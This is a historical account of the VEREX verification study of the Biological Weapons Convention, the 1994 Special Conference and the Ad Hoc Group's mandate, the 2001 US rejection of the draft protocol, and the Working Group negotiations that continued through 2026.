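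No list could be complete, however, because science changes and a state that wanted to cheat could pick an unlisted organism. Finding a listed agent would seldom be conclusive either, though Beck made an exception for the smallpox virus, which has so few lawful uses that its presence alone would be suspicious. He therefore wanted lists to be illustrative, guiding inspectors without defining what the treaty bans, and to be revised at the regular review conferences. Several governments and international bodies already had lists, so he had no doubt that experts could write one. Getting governments to agree on it was harder, and VEREX's final report described agreed lists as "difficult to construct at this stage".

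Beck described two approaches to quantities. One was to work out how much of an agent would matter militarily and use that amount as a threshold. He put an American and a Russian paper in this category, although both titles referred to legitimate or protective needs. He expected this approach to lead to long arguments, because the amount depends on the scenario and because advances in biotechnology had made data from old weapons programmes obsolete.

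Beck preferred to start with peaceful use, which is closer to the treaty's wording. States would report how much of each listed agent they produced for vaccines, medicines and other lawful purposes, and inspectors could use the figures as background when they visited a plant. For agents that nobody produces commercially, such as smallpox virus, states could agree on limits for research.

This approach avoids the argument about military scenarios, but it relies on honest declarations. A country with a large vaccine industry would also have a high baseline that could hide a diversion. Quantities are less informative for living organisms than for toxins, because a laboratory can grow a large culture from a small one, so its current stock is weak evidence of how much it could have later. VEREX reached no decision and left types and quantities among the technical questions for any future work.

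### The consensus report

Delegates from 41 states parties returned to Geneva on 13 September 1993 to agree on the final report. They had planned a "short and readable" summary of four or five pages. On 24 September, after 18 formal and 12 informal meetings, they adopted a nine-page summary with a table of the measures and more than 300 pages of annexes.

In the most important sentence of its report, at the end of the conclusions, VEREX considered that "some of the potential verification measures would contribute to strengthening the effectiveness" of the convention and improve its implementation. The experts did not say which measures they meant or how large the contribution would be.

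The paragraphs before it contain many reservations. The experts had found it difficult to assess accurately how feasible and effective all 21 measures would be. They noted concerns about cost and the technical difficulty of identifying agents, and some of the equipment was not yet on the market. Combining measures could not remove some of their limitations and might make others worse. Any measure would also have to protect trade secrets and national security.

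Supporters of verification could reply that governments had asked a technical question and received a positive answer that every participating delegation, including the American one, had accepted. They could also cite the finding that some combinations of measures gave better information, "improving the possibility of differentiating between prohibited and permitted activities", the point Lehman had doubted most. Pearson, who favoured inspections, later stressed that measures used over several years could build up a picture of a country's normal biological activity. This idea recurs in the rapporteurs' papers, but the agreed conclusions do not mention it.

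A sceptic could accept all of these findings and still reject a verification regime, because the measures might improve the chance of telling banned from permitted work yet leave it small. VEREX also concluded that the measures could enhance confidence "through increased transparency". Governments had created the voluntary confidence-building measures for much the same purpose, so a sceptic could argue for expanding those and stopping there. The conclusions support the claim that some measures would be useful, but they do not establish that any set of them would catch a determined violator. The supporters' case is therefore stronger if verification means raising the risk of exposure than if it means reliable detection.

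On 4 June 1993, the last day of the third session, the non-aligned and other developing countries raised a different complaint in a joint statement. They regretted that the work had so far concentrated on the interests of developed countries, which had the money and expertise to run it without due regard for others. They wanted measures that were as unintrusive as possible but still reliable enough to deter violations, and that did not interfere with peaceful biotechnology or national sovereignty.

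The documents support part of this. The United States alone submitted 15 working papers at that session, far more than most developing countries could have prepared. But Iranian and Brazilian experts wrote the evaluations of several measures, including interviews, visual inspection and continuous monitoring, so developing countries helped shape the findings. The September report also has a paragraph citing Article X, which gives states parties the right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The paragraph adds that nobody should use the convention to restrict such transfers.

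The US government's summary of the report, dated 23 November 1993 and kept in the FAS archive, listed five principal conclusions. It included the positive sentence, the warning against relying on any single measure and the concern about trade secrets. It left out the doubts about cost and feasibility, and the finding that combining measures could make some limitations worse. This was a fairly favourable selection from a government that had called the convention unverifiable two years earlier. The summary also reported that President Clinton, who had taken office that January, would promote new measures to help deter violations. They were meant to increase transparency about activities and facilities with possible weapons applications, but the summary did not specify whether they would include inspections.

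## The 1994 Special Conference, the Ad Hoc Group and later use of the report

### A majority asks for a conference

The states parties could act on VEREX's report only if a majority of them asked for a conference, and enough did so within months. Bulgaria's delegate said that 71 had asked, according to the BWC Special Conference's *Compte rendu analytique de la 3ème séance* (1994). A majority of the November 1993 membership was 68. The narrow margin is weak evidence of the level of support, because governments had little reason to send a request once a majority had asked.

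A preparatory committee met in April 1994 and settled on a two-week conference instead of the three weeks that some had suggested. The conference ran in Geneva from 19 to 30 September. The BWC Special Conference's *Draft Final Report* (1994) lists 79 participating states parties, with Egypt and Morocco attending as signatories that had not ratified the treaty. The delegates elected Tibor Tóth, the chairman of VEREX, president by acclamation, so he also presided over the political debate on its findings. According to the BWC Special Conference's *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (1994), he said in his opening remarks that verification had become a top priority in the disarmament negotiations that followed the 1972 treaty.

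### What delegations made of the report

Nearly every speaker praised VEREX, but they drew different conclusions from its work. Speaking for the European Union, the German delegate said the results had convinced its members that verification was possible. He wanted mandatory declarations and on-site measures, especially short-notice inspections, because weapons programmes are easy to conceal. He also pointed out that VEREX had not dealt with the alleged use of biological weapons, and that a protocol would need rules for investigating it.

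The American position had changed most. In 1991 Ronald Lehman had called the convention "not effectively verifiable". At the conference, Donald Mahley, speaking for the Clinton administration, asked for a committee to draft a legally binding protocol with off-site and on-site measures. According to the BWC Special Conference's *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (1994), he argued that mandatory measures would create an official benchmark that governments could use to spot discrepancies, ask for explanations and pursue specific concerns. He did not claim that inspectors could reliably catch a violator. This purpose was more modest than the one Lehman had said verification could not achieve, and VEREX's findings support it better.

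Mahley left the negotiators to decide whether inspectors should make routine visits to declared sites, short-notice visits to suspicious ones, or both, and how much they could see once inside. VEREX had left the same questions open. According to FAS's *Biological Weapons Convention* (1994), a US government fact sheet, the United States wanted a protocol ready for adoption at the Fourth Review Conference in 1996.

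Delegations disagreed about whether the technical work was finished. Norway thought VEREX had dealt with the main technical questions, so a new group could concentrate on law and procedure. South Korea considered the research on the 21 measures thorough enough for the conference to adopt them. China said that the measures could not conclusively separate permitted from prohibited activities and that the available technology was still inadequate. It wanted further studies and, in the meantime, better confidence-building measures. India saw the lack of an agreed list of agents and thresholds for them as a fundamental problem.

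Both sides could cite the VEREX report accurately because they applied different standards to it. China asked for conclusive results. Brazil's delegate had told the conference a day earlier that no verification regime could be foolproof and that governments would always need some political judgement to assess one another. Austria warned against perfectionism and preferred a small inspection service that would make cheating riskier.

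States also disagreed over definitions. Russia, like the Soviet Union in 1991, wanted agreed definitions, an indicative list of agents and quantitative thresholds, and called them a main condition for an effective regime. Switzerland thought that defining the ban by types and quantities could narrow it, and that such a definition would soon be out of date. The European Union, taking a middle position, thought the negotiators would at least have to consider illustrative lists.

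Iran's delegate criticized the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries that coordinate controls on dual-use goods. Within two or three years, the group had added 65 biological substances and related equipment to its controls. Iran considered this contrary to the convention and said that such controls would have to end if states were to accept demands for verification. It wanted at least an assurance of fair negotiations on the subject. Brazil and Nigeria also worried about access to technology, though Brazil was tightening its own export controls and encouraged others to do the same.

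### From the European proposal to the mandate

On 20 September Germany submitted the *Proposal for a mandate for an Ad-Hoc Working Group on Verification* (1994) on behalf of the European Union. A committee of all the delegations, chaired by Christopher Westdal of Canada, then discussed what the new group should do. Three days later Westdal summarized the discussion in the BWC Special Conference's *Non-paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994), which he described as his personal view. He found general support for a legally binding instrument covering all relevant activities and facilities, and wrote that the new group should not exclude any VEREX measure from its deliberations.

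The word "verification" was already becoming less prominent. Westdal called the VEREX report a good basis for work on "the promotion and demonstration of compliance". Delegations had suggested several names for the group, and most seemed to want one that reflected its objectives, but they eventually chose "Ad Hoc Group", which did not state any. A drafting committee under Jorge Berguño of Chile worked on the text until the last day of the conference.

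In its final report, the conference instructed the Ad Hoc Group to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", and to draft proposals for strengthening the convention, to be included, "as appropriate", in a legally binding instrument. This gave supporters of verification the negotiation that VEREX's mandate had ruled out. But the word "possible" left room for governments that still doubted whether verification would work, much as "potential" had in 1991.

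"As appropriate" could mean that the group would produce a binding instrument and decide which measures belonged in it, leaving others voluntary. Read more broadly, it also allowed the group to conclude that no binding instrument was appropriate. The narrower reading fits the debate better, since most speakers had asked for a protocol, but any government that later turned against a protocol could still use the broader one.

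The mandate set out four areas of work:

1. definitions of terms and objective criteria, such as lists of agents and threshold quantities, where particular measures needed them;
2. existing and improved confidence-building measures, which the group could build into the new regime;
3. a system of measures to promote compliance, including, "as appropriate", those that VEREX had evaluated;
4. specific measures to carry out Article X, on the peaceful exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge.

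The first area was a compromise between Russia and Switzerland. For instance, negotiators could write a list to help a government fill in a declaration without using it to define what Article I prohibits. The second addressed several delegations' complaint that too few states were sending the voluntary reports.

Under the third area, the negotiators could choose which of VEREX's 21 measures to include and could add others, such as investigations of alleged use. Measures had to be reliable, cost-effective and non-discriminatory, and no more intrusive than an effective system required. Reliability and low intrusion often conflict, but the mandate did not specify how to balance them.

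The fourth area met part of Iran's demand by making peaceful cooperation a subject of the same negotiation. Because the group would adopt its report by consensus, a government dissatisfied with the trade provisions could hold up the inspection provisions, and vice versa. This linkage probably helped the conference reach agreement, but it also made a final deal harder. The delegates also allowed for a special conference after 1996 if the work was not finished by then, as Russia had suggested.

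### What became of the 21 measures

The Ad Hoc Group began work in January 1995 with Tóth as chair. It did not have a protocol ready for the 1996 review. By March 1997 it had received another 38 working papers, and its members were still discussing the possible structure of an instrument (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). That summer it moved to a "rolling text", a single draft in which square brackets marked the disputed words.

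The argument over definitions continued in the draft. Some delegations held that defining the terms of Article I would indirectly amend the convention, contrary to the group's mandate. Others considered definitions essential for verification, according to a later report of the BWC Ad Hoc Group. Delegations also disagreed on whether any definitions should go in the main text or an annex.

On 30 March 2001 Tóth issued a composite text that replaced the remaining bracketed passages with his own compromises. The proposed system was based on declarations, which VEREX had found to be the most useful measure in combination with others. States would have to report on biological defence programmes, high-containment laboratories, certain production plants and some work with listed agents. A new international organization would check the declarations through randomly selected visits and have procedures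 for clarifying doubts about them.

A state that suspected another of a violation could request an investigation of a facility. Investigators could then use most of the on-site tools that VEREX had studied, including interviews, audits, checks of key equipment and sampling. The text also provided for field investigations of alleged use. Managed access rules would let the host protect confidential information.

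The system made no regular use of satellites, surveillance aircraft or continuous monitoring. This selection broadly followed the experts' ratings, but the draft also separated measures that the experts had thought most useful together. Sampling remained mainly a tool for investigations, so a team on a random visit would usually have to rely on what it saw, read and heard. That made the visits easier for companies to accept but less likely to resolve a serious doubt.

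### The American rejection

Mahley had asked for a binding protocol in 1994, but on 25 July 2001, with George W. Bush now president, he told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the composite text. He said that the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. His government also feared that it would weaken export controls. He thought further changes to the text could not solve these problems, because the traditional approach to arms control did not suit biological weapons.

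Supporters of the protocol strongly disagreed. Graham Pearson, who had helped lead VEREX's work on combinations, wrote a reply with two other British specialists, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, calling the rejection "a huge mistake based on illusions" in the title. They argued that governments should judge the protocol by what it would add to the existing convention, which had no enforceable declarations or inspections. Critics of the rejection also complained that the United States had dismissed the protocol as too weak after negotiators weakened parts of the text to meet American concerns.

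Mahley's first objection is consistent with VEREX's findings, because the experts never claimed that any set of measures would reliably expose a determined violator. But that was also true in 1994, when the United States wanted a protocol anyway. Trial inspections from the VEREX period provided limited evidence on business secrets, which somewhat favoured the protocol.

The American objections were hard to satisfy together because giving inspectors more access would have improved their chances of detecting violations but also exposed more secrets. A government that put a high value on both detection and secrecy could reasonably conclude that no revision would help. Many other governments were willing to accept a modest risk for a modest gain, and VEREX had deliberately left that political choice to governments.

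The negotiators suspended their work that summer. In an account on The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, Jean Pascal Zanders recalls that the United States then tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate at the Fifth Review Conference in late 2001. The conference broke off and resumed a year later. The mandate survived because ending it also required consensus, but the group has not met since.

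### Which technical limits have eased

Revill, Borrie and Lennane argued in 2022 that enough had changed since VEREX to justify another look at verification. Identifying organisms has become much easier because a modern sequencer can read the DNA in a sample without anyone having to choose a target first. In *Real-time, portable genome sequencing for Ebola surveillance* (2016), Joshua Quick and colleagues showed how portable sequencing had become. They took their equipment to Guinea in ordinary airline luggage, sequenced 142 virus samples from the 2015 outbreak and could produce results within 24 hours of receiving a sample.

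This would reduce two of the problems that VEREX described, the lack of tests for some agents and the need to guess which organism to look for. It would help less with toxins, since a purified toxin may contain little or no DNA. A team would still have to sample the right place.

Commercial satellite images are also far sharper now than those VEREX assessed. They can show details of about 30 centimetres, and some companies photograph most of the Earth's land surface every day. Analysts can therefore date a building's construction or notice unusual traffic much more easily. They still cannot see which microbes are growing inside a building, which was the main reason VEREX gave satellite imagery a low rating.

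Neither technology can establish purpose. A genome may show that a laboratory holds a dangerous strain, or even that someone has altered it, but vaccine researchers alter dangerous strains too. Inspectors would still need the records, interviews and production figures that VEREX recommended.

Protecting trade secrets may even have become harder. A sequencer that reads everything in a sample will also read a company's own production strain. One solution would be to run the analysis at the plant and show the inspectors only matches with an agreed list of agents, but that would bring back the problem of agreeing on a list.

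### The working group since 2022

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference created a new Working Group, open to all states parties, to "identify, examine and develop" measures for strengthening the convention. The first two verbs come from VEREX's mandate. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics, which also include scientific developments, assistance after an attack and peaceful cooperation. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the decision, which allows for "possible legally-binding measures". The decision also states that the new group does not change or replace the 1994 mandate, so governments that still want to revive the Ad Hoc Group did not have to give up that position.

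The conference also reused the 1991 procedure. The Working Group must adopt its report by consensus, but states parties can request a special conference to consider it before the next review conference. The same rule led to the 1994 special conference in Geneva on the VEREX report.

Its members have had to return to old arguments about what the treaty was meant to include. In December 2023 the head of the convention's UN support unit gave them a history of the subject. That history, Feakes's *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023), quotes a First Review Conference document describing the convention as "based on national rather than on international means of verification". CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that China now supports a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. In 1994 China had mainly asked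 for more study. The United States wanted such a protocol in 1994, but in August 2026 it raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

The group missed its preferred deadline of the end of 2025. Its Seventh Session closed that December without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and the group scheduled more meetings for 2026. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, describes broad support for the draft but names Iran and Russia as the delegations that had recently objected. Export controls remain among the hardest subjects. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, describes much the same division as in 1994, between states that want easier access to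 technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse transfers.

By the end of the August session, delegations had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, including almost all of the disputed points on what future verification talks should cover, but every agreed paragraph remains provisional until the group adopts the whole report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

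Artificial intelligence has entered the debate as both a threat and a possible tool. The group's chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, cited reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that he wanted to pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Guthrie doubted that governments would trust a shared system if nobody could see how it reached its conclusions, and noted that training it on classified information could lead to leaks. The proposal also doesn't solve VEREX's basic problem, because software can compare declarations with other data but still needs evidence of what a facility is for.

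The Tenth Session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to reach consensus that week and warned that AI and biotechnology were making biology's destructive power more accessible (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He also said that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

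The draft before the delegates would set up another open-ended working group to discuss compliance and verification, starting after the 2027 review conference, but would not create a verification system. In an account of the 2025 talks, CBW Events expected the group to report to the following review conference, due in 2032, and hoped substantive negotiations would follow.
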